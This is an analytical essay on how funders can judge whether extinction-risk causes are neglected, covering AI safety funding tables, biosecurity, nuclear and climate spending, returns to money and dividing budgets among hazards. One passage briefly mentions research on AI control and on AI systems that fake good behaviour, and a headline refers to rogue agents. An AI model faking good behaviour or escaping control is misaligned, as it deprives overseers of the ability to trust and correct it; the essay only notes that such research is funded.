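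Government spending is hard to count because much of it reduces a risk unintentionally. Hospitals and flu vaccines, for example, would be useful in an engineered pandemic, although governments didn't buy them for that purpose. Since excluding this spending understates the effort and including all of it overstates it, a rough compromise is to weight each sum by how useful it is against the hazard. If general health spending is a tenth as useful as targeted work, $1 billion of it counts as $100 million.

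### Ice cream and dung beetles

The best-known claim about neglect comes from Toby Ord, who says that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that Ord made this comparison at an NTI seminar. The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018.

The comparison with ice cream doesn't show that spending is too low. Shulman and Thornley's whole package of projects would cost less than $40 billion a year, and correcting the units in Jones's model gives about $56 billion a year for the United States. A government could follow either recommendation and still spend less than the world spends on ice cream. The early asteroid search found 93% of its targets on about $4 million a year.

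Whether an area counts as neglected also depends on how broadly it is defined. One rough estimate puts all public and private spending on preventing and containing disease outbreaks at up to $130 billion a year. Even half that is more than people spend on ice cream.

The academic version of the complaint concerns dung beetles. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* describes Bostrom lamenting that researchers write far too many papers on less important subjects such as these. In 2019 the blog post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* checked this on Google Scholar, counting publications since 2018:

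| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| The same, leaving out entries that are only citations | 1,080 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma ray bursts | 1,180 |

With one box unticked, the searches returned more papers for extinction than for beetles. But many of the papers from the longest search had nothing to do with human survival, whereas the beetle papers were about beetles, so the post concluded that there were more papers on beetles after all.

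The choice of insect affects the comparison even more. An older search for Coleoptera, the order that contains all beetles, returned 245,000 results, against fewer than 1,200 for "human extinction". Dung beetles get about four times as many results as extinction, and beetles in general get about 200 times as many. Searching for "human extinction" also misses papers on vaccine design or missile warning systems that never mention extinction, and these may do more to prevent it than many papers that mention it.

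A more useful comparison divides the money by the harm. A 1% chance this century of killing 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths a year, so $100 million a year comes to $125 per expected death. The $10–15 million a year that philanthropists used to spend on lead poisoning comes to only $7 to $10 for each of its 1.5 million annual deaths. By this measure lead was more than ten times as neglected as the invented hazard. (Counting future generations would reverse the order, which is a reason to say openly whether the comparison includes them.)

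Analysts can also compare spending with the amount that a cost-benefit analysis would justify, but that amount is only as reliable as the estimate of what the money achieves. If the danger is growing, a third option is to compare spending with whatever is making it grow, since a field whose budget doubles while the danger triples has fallen behind.

### AI safety

Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, compiles the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists 13 funders and was last updated on 1 November. Many of its figures for 2026 are plans, so the table also includes a stricter count. This count replaces each of the five largest plans with grants or money that the funder had already announced, or with the funder's 2025 level.

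| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stricter count for 2026 | Basis of the stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | $527M | Grants listed or announced by 1 November |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | $130M | Grants it said in June that it was finalising |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | $60M | 2025 level, as the target is no longer on its website |
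| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | $30M | 2025 level, as the plan covers other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100M | $60M | Money raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | $64M | No change |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | $45M | No change |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M | $93M | No change |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | **$1,009M** | |

Coefficient Giving makes the largest difference. According to its profile in the bulletin, the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally, including pandemics. Even the $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks of all kinds. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to AI safety, AI security and training people for the field. The public database also omits some large grants, including one of $160 million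 announced in July 2026 and one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research.

Some money appears in two rows. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and another fund sent nearly $3 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund thinks such overlaps hardly affect the total, and the known cases support this. Several rows also depend on the same people, which matters more. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million and is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of the 2025 total, so if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds, the field could become much more neglected within a year.

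The bulletin is a guide for people seeking grants, so its totals do not cover everything that companies and governments spend. The largest gap is probably what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run most advanced AI, has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The British government funds its AI Security Institute, which also runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million. That fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the 13 funders in the table, so adding it would count some money twice.

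In 2020 Ord wrote that the world spent tens of millions of dollars a year on making AI safe. An applicant who still quotes this figure understates current spending by a factor of ten or more. At $1 billion a year, an extra $10 million is a 1% increase, and on the invented request's assumptions each expected life costs $12,500. But $1 billion is under 2% of the $56 billion a year that Jones's corrected model gives. AI safety is no longer a tiny field, but it may still be far too small if Jones is roughly right about what the money can achieve.

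Much more funding could be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar estimate by adding up the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees, roughly $370 billion, and assuming they would give away a tenth each year. Ransohoff's figure could approach $100 billion a year if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Berger's estimate depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned.

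The $40 billion is for every cause, from museums to malaria. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders expect to give in 2026. If 1% did, it would be $400 million. A funder considering a three-year project should include its best guess at what will arrive within those three years and ignore the rest. (Money that comes from AI companies' shares also creates a conflict of interest, which is a separate reason for care.)

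Publication counts are another measure of neglect. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a group that tracks research on new technology, found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. It used a very broad definition of AI safety and counted only articles with English titles and abstracts.

A newer count covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each title and abstract and decided whether the paper was about the safety of advanced AI:

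| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The old 2% and the new 8.3% are not directly comparable because the two counts use different definitions and venues. The conference count included only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, just under 1% of the total, so it is stricter than ETO's. By the conference count alone, safety's share has risen more than fivefold since 2023. The 2% figure is out of date because it covers a period that ended before most of this growth.

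Even so, the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers can widen while safety's share rises. Between 2023 and 2025 the conferences accepted 643 more safety papers a year and almost 5,000 more papers of other kinds. If safety work has to keep pace with progress in AI, the growth in other papers matters as much as the growth in safety papers.

Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only about 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The search probably missed some links, but most of the growth seems to come from researchers who could not be found through a list of specialist funders.

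Publication counts can also mislead, by making an area look more neglected than it is. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 concerned AI control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. But a single $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research paid for work on control and on AI systems that fake good behaviour. Researchers in this area often publish reports and blog posts, which a count of conference papers leaves out. A funder should look at both money and publications before accepting that nobody works on a problem.

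### Biosecurity and nuclear war

Founders Pledge's donor guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argues that governments and philanthropists spend billions on health security but disproportionately neglect the most dangerous threats. The best available estimate of philanthropy in the area supports this, although it dates from early 2024 and took its author only about 40 hours. It puts charitable spending on biosecurity at roughly $1 billion a year, with a best guess of $700 million to $1.1 billion, most of it from the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation.

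About $38 million, or under 4%, went to what the author counted as priorities for the worst cases, such as preventing bioterrorism and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The author thought it highly unlikely that the true share was above 5%. But the author assumed that each foundation divides its money equally among the areas it works in, and did not count rapid vaccine development or disease surveillance as priorities. Both could help against an engineered pathogen, and including them raises the share to 53%.

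The right percentage depends on the purpose. A vaccine programme built for influenza might do little against a pathogen designed to defeat vaccines, so a funder worried about extinction, unlike one worried about pandemics in general, has reason to stay close to the lower figure. The applicant should say which danger the count refers to, and use the same danger when estimating the probability.

Government spending is far larger. The United States spent about $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023. The estimate puts the total for all governments at up to $100 billion, though its author considers this an upper bound and thinks the true figure could easily be half that. An earlier version gave $88 billion for the United States alone, until a reader pointed out that this was a five-year funding request, not one year's spending. Budget documents mix requests with approved spending and single years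 with longer periods, so a funder should check the original document before relying on any large total.

The estimate also needs updating. By November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had appointed a head of bio-resilience, and BlueDot Impact was offering grants for biosecurity projects, including all ten that it had listed as projects it wanted someone to start. The share aimed at the worst cases has probably risen since 2024, but nobody has repeated the count.

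For nuclear war, the gap between charitable and government spending is even wider. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, which summarises more than 25 conversations with people in the field in early 2024, gives a guess of about $30 million for total philanthropic funding of nuclear security. Nuclear-armed states spend tens of billions of dollars a year on their arsenals.

Adding those sums together would be a mistake, because some of the spending might increase the danger. Better locks on warheads and more reliable warning systems make an accidental war less likely. New missiles might deter a war, or they might make one more likely or more destructive, and experts disagree about which. A funder should not count spending as work on the problem if it could either raise or lower the danger. The remaining spending is still much more than $30 million, because governments also pay for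 diplomacy and inspections.

The philanthropic figure is most useful to an applicant whose work governments can't easily do, such as criticising a government's own nuclear plans. That whole field might amount to a few tens of millions of dollars, so $10 million would noticeably enlarge it. For an applicant who wants to improve military warning systems, the relevant figure is the state's budget, because a defence ministry works on the same problem.

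### Whether researchers avoid the worst climate outcomes

Climate change attracts so much money and research that few people would call the whole subject neglected. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue more narrowly that researchers pay too little attention to outcomes that could cause societal collapse or, in the worst case, human extinction. They suggest that scientists have focused on 1.5°C and 2°C of warming because governments chose those targets, and that a culture of caution makes scientists reluctant to sound alarmist.

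*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted how often each temperature written in the form "3°C" appeared in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It compared those counts with how likely that much warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% and received less than 1% of the mentions.

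These results depend heavily on the assumed concentration of 700 parts per million. Jehn and colleagues also considered 550, the level they say governments' stated policies would lead to. At 550, mentions and probabilities roughly match if they leave out a special report on 1.5°C that governments had requested. With that report included, the two match at about 450. The mismatch is therefore much smaller if governments carry out their stated policies than if emissions stay high.

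*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, the follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, counts mentions of temperatures, so it doesn't depend on choosing a concentration. The IPCC's first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were above 2°C. Leaving out the special report would lower the share of mentions for 1.5°C only from 49% to 45%. Only 10% to 40% of mentions above 4°C concerned a change in the global average. Many mentions of high temperatures referred instead to things such as local warming or the distant past.

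Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. About half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts were of the highest-emissions scenario, which many researchers now consider implausible. Burgess and colleagues argue that more emphasis on catastrophe could crowd out research on more likely futures.

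Both counts can be correct. A paper may mention 1.5°C several times because it is the official target, but then model what happens to fish under the highest emissions scenario, which implies more than 4°C of warming. A commenter on the follow-up made this point about research on climate impacts. Another suggested checking how many mentions of low temperature rises appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement". This would be a good test because it would separate discussion of policy from research on the effects of warming.

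*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe, since a scenario describes only emissions. Disaster also depends on how the climate responds, what damage follows, how fragile societies are and how people react. This objection is good, but it applies equally to counting temperatures. A study of crop yields at 4°C is about extreme warming but may not address whether failed harvests would lead to war. Neither side has counted the studies that do address such consequences.

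Kemp and colleagues also calculate that if the five stages are independent and each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5%. This calculation assumes that a bad result at any one stage is enough to cause catastrophe, but high emissions do not kill anyone unless the climate responds and damage follows. If all five stages had to go wrong, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of catastrophe would be one in 10 billion. The real stages influence one another, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk.

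The amount of research on a risk can also differ from the amount of public attention it gets. Galiani and colleagues found, in a 2026 paper quoted in a Spectator Australia opinion column, that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of its technical evidence, and that newspapers lean further. This weakens any claim that the public hears only a mild version of the evidence, but it is consistent with the claim that few researchers study collapse.

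The claim that "nobody studies warming above 3°C" is false. An applicant who wants to study how simultaneous harvest failures might spread into financial crisis and war can more plausibly call the subject neglected, but should still list the existing studies.

### Why governments might spend too little

Economic theory gives some reason to expect neglect before anybody counts the money. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, set out the argument in a May 2026 lecture, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). If M is the effort that goes into prevention, the benefit to society of a little more effort exceeds the benefit to whoever pays for it:

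MSB(M) > MPB(M)

Human survival is a global public good, so every country benefits from it whether or not that country has paid, and each government can hope that another will pay. Most of the people who would benefit may not have been born yet, and they can't vote, buy insurance or sue. This counts as a failure only for someone who gives future people moral weight. Companies profit from more powerful technology but capture only part of the benefit from making it safe. Leigh adds that nobody has the long records insurers would need to price the risk, and that politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens.

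These are good reasons to expect too little spending, but they do not show how large the shortfall is. Australia has about 27 million people, a third of 1% of the world's population. If it paid for the whole invented request, about 27 of the 8,000 lives saved in expectation would be Australian, at roughly $370,000 each. That is well below what rich countries' governments pay to save a life through road safety or pollution rules. On the applicant's figures, even a fairly small country acting alone and counting only its own citizens should pay. Free-riding can explain why Australia might wait for the United States to pay first, but it can't easily explain why neither country pays.

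Another explanation is that officials don't believe the applicant's figures. A government that found a danger negligible, or found no project likely to reduce it, would spend as little as one that was free-riding. Low spending alone is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Better evidence would be a case where officials accepted the risk estimate, agreed that a project would work, and still refused to fund it because most of the benefit would go to foreigners or later generations.

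A less obvious explanation comes from Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*. People who may not live to enjoy a benefit have a reason to prefer one now, so danger makes them impatient. Let m be a person's own chance of dying in a given year and M the chance that humanity dies out. If people are purely selfish, a benefit next year is worth (1 − M)(1 − m) times as much as one today, and the two dangers count equally. If they care about their descendants as much as themselves, and the population is stable, the factor becomes

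1 − M

The personal risk of death doesn't make people care less about the future, because when one member of a family dies, another is there to enjoy the benefit. Nobody is left after extinction, so having children gives no protection against that risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will care less about the future and so be less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

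The fear of extinction would probably add very little to the impatience people already have. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over a century is about 0.18% a year. Discounting at that rate, a benefit 50 years away keeps 91% of its value. Economists' models of whole economies typically discount the future by about 5% a year, which leaves less than a tenth of its value. In experiments, the average person discounts by about 33% a year.

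The model also contains no decision about prevention. It shows how risk affects the value of later benefits, and Growiec and Prettner infer the effect on prevention from that. Someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to pay to reduce it, so learning that the risk is real should at first make that person more willing to pay. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for projects that people believe will lower the risk. People may support these because they can then expect a longer future. That exception covers every project a funder should be considering.

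## Estimating what the next dollar does and dividing a budget

Low spending by others matters to a funder mainly because it suggests that returns are still high. If people take the best opportunities first, a field that has received little money should still have good ones left. How much better these are than the opportunities in a crowded field depends on how fast returns fall as spending rises. The usual assumption is that benefit grows with the logarithm of spending.

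### Logarithmic returns

Under this assumption, every doubling of a field's resources buys the same benefit. If B is the benefit, R is the resources and k is a constant that differs from field to field, then

B = k ln R + constant

dB/dR = k/R

The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total already being spent. In the version of the invented request where the 1% is the chance of a catastrophe and one catastrophe in ten kills everyone, saving each expected life costs about $6,600 when others spend $100 million a year. If others treble their spending to $300 million, the cost trebles to about $20,000. This happens even if the applicant's plan is unchanged, because other people will have done the easier work.

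Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might follow this pattern. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others but no more useful to solve. If about as many problems cost $1–10 million as cost $10–100 million, solving the second group brings the same benefit as solving the first for ten times the money.

In one of Cotton-Barratt's illustrations, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of effort, and each later problem takes 5% more than the one before. If researchers work from easiest to hardest, the next problem takes about 11 units after 200 units of total effort, and about 51 after 1,000. The return on effort therefore falls by a factor of 4.6 between those points, close to the factor of five that the logarithmic rule predicts. If researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, the return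 falls by a factor of about four.

The evidence for logarithmic returns comes mostly from fields whose resources grow exponentially. In such fields, logarithmic returns imply steady progress, because each year's growth in resources adds the same amount of progress. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt adds that the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while the resources going into them grew exponentially, though easy discoveries running out may not fully explain this.

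A field's record can also show how large k is. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months. Extinction risk has no such record, so the applicant's value for k is a judgement.

If each 10% increase in resources removes one part in 10,000 of the hazard, raising the field's budget from $100 million to $1 billion would remove only about 0.24% of it. The extra $900 million would save lives at an average cost of roughly $24,500 each, compared with $6,600 for the first $10 million. Both figures are relevant to a funder who hopes to expand the field.

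The logarithmic rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Taken literally, it implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable and that benefits grow without limit. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites counted leading contributors to a field and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. With square-root returns, tripling the field's spending would raise the cost per life from $6,600 to only about $11,400. The rule also applies to the total a field has ever received, so annual budgets are a fair substitute only if the field has been growing at a steady rate.

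### When low spending is a bad sign

Diminishing returns alone don't make neglected areas good places to give. Suppose all other funders shared your values and knew exactly what each field could do with money. With logarithmic returns, they would fund each field in proportion to its potential, k, until k/R was the same everywhere. A field with $10 million would then have a tenth of the potential of a field with $100 million, and the next dollar would achieve the same in both. A field with no money would be one they had all judged worse.

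Real funders disagree about values and make mistakes, so neglect is some evidence that the next dollar would do more good. But it is weaker evidence than the logarithmic rule suggests whenever other funders know something you don't. If two hazards look equally serious and tractable, but one attracts ten times as much money, its funders may have found a good reason to favour it.

Returns can also rise before they fall. A campaign for a law achieves little until it has persuaded a majority of legislators. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have left the world with almost no chance of getting a vaccine, because nobody could have distributed one to billions of people for $2 million.

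The same thing could happen with the invented request. Suppose that the $10 million is for part of a detection network that costs $50 million and works only when complete, and that the whole network would save 7,600 expected lives. The average cost is then $6,600 per life. If other donors have firmly promised $40 million, the last $10 million makes the network work, at about $1,300 per life. If nobody else ever gives, the first $10 million saves no one. Here the less neglected project is the better one to fund. (Five donors who each claim all 7,600 lives will have counted them five times.)

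Feng argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Solar power, one of Feng's examples, dominated a record $386 billion of investment in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More solar panels make it worthwhile to build storage and charging stations, which make further panels more useful.

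This is a good reason not to dismiss solar power as crowded, but it is weaker evidence of increasing returns. Production costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time output doubles, so an extra panel lowers the price less than it did when there were few. Cotton-Barratt treats such cost curves as an example of logarithmic returns.

Carl Shulman has defended the use of neglectedness in a discussion on the same forum. One of his arguments is that any extremely cheap way of doing good must run out. Someone may occasionally be able to save a life for $100, but there can't be trillions of dollars' worth of such opportunities, because they would save more people than exist. Similarly, the probability of extinction can't fall below zero. Returns must therefore fall eventually, but in a field with $20 million a year they may still be rising.

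Shulman also pointed to evidence that innovation takes more and more researchers. His critic replied that this evidence concerns percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, yet each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors. That reply works for transistors, because people want the total, but not for a risk. If $100 million halves a risk of 1%, and another $100 million halves what is left, the first sum removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes 0.25.

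The two also disagreed about politics. Shulman thought that research on lobbying and campaign spending suggested diminishing returns, while the critic thought the research didn't show that a second dollar achieves less than the first. Shulman accepted that young movements can have compounding returns, because each recruit may bring in others. He added that effective altruists had already done well by looking for neglected causes, and that in practice they also examine why a cause is neglected.

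### Estimating the effect directly

Neglectedness is useful only as a clue to marginal cost-effectiveness, so a funder who can estimate marginal cost-effectiveness directly doesn't need to know how neglected a cause is. For example, Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would save lives at about $2.50 each, counting future generations. Making that estimate requires knowing the system's cost and its effect on the risk, but not how much others spend on asteroids.

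The three-part method is more useful for AI safety, where a funder may find it easier to judge what doubling the field would achieve than what $1,000 would. But it makes it especially easy to overrate a project by defining its problem too broadly. By a common rule of thumb, tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100. An applicant can exploit this by redefining the problem to include others that are vast, neglected and nearly hopeless. If the broader problem is 1,000 times as important and the funder lowers tractability by only a factor of 100, the same project looks ten times better.

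An applicant who wants to study AI security could make the problem seem larger by describing it as "making the long-term future go well". Counting only the part of the problem that the project could affect corrects for this.

### Why others have stayed away

A better question than how little others spend is whether they have neglected the area for reasons unrelated to its value. Shulman and his critic agreed on this. The answer can turn the same low total into a good sign or a bad one:

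| Why others spend little | What a funder might conclude |
|---|---|
| Most of the people who would benefit live abroad or have not been born | A good sign, if the funder counts those people |
| The idea is new and hardly anyone has examined it | Uncertain, so a small grant may be worth making for what it would teach |
| Other funders investigated it and declined | A bad sign, unless they were looking for something else |
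| Earlier projects failed | A bad sign, unless the applicant can say what has changed |
| No organisation is ready to use the money | The first grants may have to create one |

The first two explanations are common in work on extinction. A funder who cares about people in other countries can find opportunities that a national health ministry passed over. Newness can matter even more, because only a handful of people may ever have looked at an unfunded project in a small field, whereas a low share price usually means that many analysts have looked at a company and disliked it.

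A funder can often find out which explanation applies by asking the applicant who has turned the project down and then calling those people. This takes little effort relative to the size of a $10 million grant. It also tests the applicant's claim that "nobody funds this", which sometimes means that several people considered the project and said no.

### How much a field can absorb

Good opportunities may also not be able to use more money yet. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on course to commit almost three times as much to AI safety as in 2025. It had committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants had risen from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

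Under the logarithmic rule, when a whole field's resources triple, the next dollar does a third as much as before. Coefficient Giving is more optimistic and says it is finding many opportunities that excite it. Both could be right, because the rule assumes a fixed set of problems and rapid progress in AI has created new ones. But a grantmaker's excitement is weak evidence about returns, and no one has measured whether the grants made in August reduce risk as much per dollar as those made two years earlier.

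Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has responded by making larger grants and cutting steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The invented applicant is asking for the same sum, and a funder working at that speed would have little time to check the inputs examined so far. Delay has drawbacks too, because an organisation needs time to hire and plan before it can use a grant.

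Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. If they distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17–33 million on average. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that too few people had applied for the organisation's grantmaking jobs by the original deadline. It also describes a shortage of founders, but argues that grantmakers with enough time can help find them. Recruiters have a reason to stress a staff shortage, but the extended deadline is some evidence that the shortage is real.

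When skilled people are scarce, a grant may move them between projects instead of adding to the work. If the invented applicant hires 20 researchers, and half of them would otherwise have done equally useful work on the same hazard elsewhere, the grant adds only half of what it appears to. The cost per expected life then doubles from $6,600 to about $13,200. Feng points out that money can move quickly between causes, but expertise takes years to build and doesn't transfer easily. Training new researchers might therefore do more than offering higher salaries to existing ones, although it is slower.

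### Dividing a budget among extinction risks

Suppose that a funder has chosen to work on extinction and must divide a budget among several hazards. Humanity has to survive all of them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best division when the hazards are independent. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving hazard i without new money, vᵢ the money it gets, and aᵢ the increase in that chance for each unit of money. The chance of surviving everything is the product

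S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

An extra unit spent on the first of two hazards raises S by a₁ multiplied by the chance of surviving the second. Protection against one hazard is worth more when the other is unlikely to kill everyone anyway. The funder should therefore give the next dollar to the hazard with the lowest value of

chance of survival ÷ responsiveness to money

and keep going until another hazard's ratio is equally low. From then on, the money should keep the two ratios equal. Elga and colleagues call this ratio "complacency", because a high value means that the hazard needs less attention.

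Take two hazards that humanity has a 0.6 and a 0.7 chance of surviving. Spending the whole budget on either would raise its figure by 0.2. The ratios are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Since each hazard's ratio rises by 1 if it gets the whole budget, the first needs half the budget to catch up with the second. They then share the other half equally, so the best split is 75% and 25%:

| Share for the first hazard | Share for the second | Chance of surviving both |
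|---|---|---|
| No new spending | No new spending | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

The best split beats an equal one by only a quarter of a percentage point, while spending the money at all adds 14 points. The difference can be much larger when the chances of survival are low and unequal. In an example from the paper, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one hazard and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8).

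### What people do with the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in this way. American participants played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. In each task they divided an imaginary $100 million among three possible disasters, knowing how likely each was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Each person did six of the 120 tasks. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 2,072 participants across the two experiments.

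Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is zero when one disaster gets everything and about 1.10 when each gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. Part of the gap may come from averaging people together, since a group whose members each favour a different disaster looks balanced even if no member's allocation is.

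Participants also paid too little attention to how likely each disaster was. The researchers fitted a simple rule to the best allocations and to the participants' choices, with one weight for the chance of survival and another for responsiveness to money. In the first experiment, the participants' weight for responsiveness was about four-fifths of the ideal, but their weight for the chance of survival was only about a quarter. As a result, they gave too little money to the most likely disasters.

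Different wording didn't help. In the second experiment, one group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group also saw how many times the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is enough to rank the options. Both groups gave even less weight to the chance of survival, and 59% of the people who saw the multipliers failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. (The paper also reports that average allocations did not differ between versions, but they could not have done, because three shares of a budget always average a third.)

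Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. This is sensible for any funder who can estimate the inputs. The experiment's participants were members of the public. Professional grantmakers might do better, but nobody has yet run the experiment on them.

### When the multiplication hardly matters

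The risks in the experiment were enormous. A commenter on a forum post about the study pointed out that in one example the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. With realistic risks, the commenter argued, a funder can simply add up the reductions in risk. Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one hazard and a 99% chance of surviving another, slightly raising the first chance is worth 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80% instead, raising it is worth about 24% more.

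For the hazards that funders compare, the difference is smaller still. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave median probabilities of extinction of 3% from AI and 0.55% from nuclear war. On those figures, cutting the AI risk by a given number of percentage points is worth about 2.5% more than cutting the nuclear risk by the same amount. Published estimates of the cost of reducing extinction risk differ by factors of hundreds, so a funder should worry far more about those estimates than about the multiplication.

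Diminishing returns matter more, and Elga and colleagues leave them out for simplicity. In their model each hazard responds to money at a constant rate. Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic and the risks are small. Others already spend $100 million on hazard A and $40 million on hazard B, and doubling the spending on A would remove twice as much risk as doubling it on B. The first dollar then does 25% more good if it goes to B. A donor with $1 million should give it all to B, but a funder with $40 million should not:

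| Use of $40 million | Risk removed (in the same arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| All to A | 0.67 |
| All to B | 0.69 |
| $20 million to each | 0.77 |

The first $10 million should go to B, which makes the two returns equal. After that, A should get $2 for every $1 that goes to B. Spreading money evenly was a mistake in the experiment because the instructions ruled out diminishing returns, but the same habit may work quite well for a large funder outside the experiment.

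### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Comparing extinction work with malaria nets is harder than comparing two extinction risks, because the answer depends on whether future generations count. One approach is to give each moral outlook its own budget. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended this approach in 2016 under the name "worldview diversification". He argued that a funder who finds several worldviews plausible should put substantial resources behind each, partly because returns diminish within each one.

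The alternative is to average across the worldviews, and the largest numbers then tend to win. Suppose that $1 million spent on nets saves about 220 lives. The invented request, at $6,600 per life, saves about 150 expected lives for the same money if only present people count. If future people count too, and risk later falls to 0.1% per century, it saves about 100,000. A funder who gives the second view a mere 1% chance of being right would calculate

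0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 150 ≈ 1,150 expected lives

and would spend everything on extinction. With separate budgets, a funder who gives that view a 20% chance might set aside 20% of the money for it and let the other view spend 80%.

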